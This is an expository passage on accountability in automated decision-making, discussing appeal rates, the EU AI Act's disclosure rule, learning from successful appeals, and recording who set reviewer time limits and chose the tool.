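Accountability has value even when it prevents no errors. Someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want a person to explain why, and a court needs someone to question. Accountability may also make reviewers more careful, though they could instead protect themselves, for example by always following the tool so that nobody can blame them for overriding it.

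A right of appeal is a weak substitute for catching errors beforehand, because many people don't use it. Cigna, for example, reportedly expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. People are also less likely to question an automated decision if they don't know it was automated. Article 26 of the EU AI Act should help, since it will require organisations to tell people when certain kinds of high-risk system make or assist decisions about them.

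Studying appeals can improve safety later. Each successful appeal confirms an error, and reviewers rarely get such confirmation. If most of the successful appeals in one month involve the same employer or clinic, the monitoring team can start by investigating it. But the people who appeal are not a random sample, so an office also needs to audit decisions that nobody has challenged.

Accountability works only if the organisation names people who could have prevented the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when reviewers have the responsibility but not the power. Sterz and colleagues would not hold such a reviewer morally responsible. An organisation that gives a reviewer 20 seconds per case should therefore record who set that limit, who chose the tool, and who decided to keep using it after the last audit. Someone harmed by a decision could then hold those people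 to account as well as the reviewer.
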